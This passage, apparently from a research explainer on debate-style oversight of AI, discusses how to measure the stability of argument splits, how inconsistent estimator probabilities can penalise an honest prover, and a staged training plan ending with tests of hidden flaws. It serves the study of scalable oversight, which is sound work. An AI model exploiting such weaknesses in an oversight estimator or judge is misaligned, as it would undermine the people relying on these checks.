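| More than half of 12 pieces, all hold | 0 | 0.005 | 2 |
| One true alternative | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing one probability at a time makes a majority look perfectly stable and hides most of a proof's instability. Using independent errors gives a better estimate for the proof but still greatly overstates the stability of majorities.

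Step 2 also detects the drifting subclaims that Guan and Hou observed. If the judge gives the same verdict for every combination, the level is 0. The experimenter should count this as a failed split rather than a very stable one.

One possible shortcut is to tell a model that some subclaims have become less likely and ask for a new probability of the conclusion. This would measure how the model responds to changed numbers, so a model that ignores them would make any argument look stable. An experimenter who uses this shortcut should first try it on arguments whose stability is known, such as a ten-step proof.

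Designers also need to know how consistent the estimator's probabilities are with one another. As in the prime-number example, ten independent probabilities of 0.9 imply only 0.35 for a conclusion that needs all ten steps. If the estimator had first given that conclusion 0.9, and the conclusion was true, an honest prover that said "too low" would lose 0.55 times the stake, although the estimator may just be bad at combining probabilities. Guan and Hou compared each probability with the judge's label, so their scores do not measure such contradictions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting the estimates from a language model either by sampling several answers to the same question or by reading off the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "true" and "false".

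Guan and Hou recommend a sequence of steps for future experiments. Experimenters would first test the judge on claims with mechanically checkable answers, then collect splits from an untrained model and keep the coherent ones. They would train the estimator on those splits alone, then train the prover against a fixed estimator, and only then train both together. Tests with hidden flaws would come last. Once the coherent splits are available, an experimenter could compute stability levels and report the share of questions for which the model's best split stays within a limit such as ρ = 4. A low share would be a reason to ask for different kinds of argument, or to set the stakes for a higher ρ, before any debate training.
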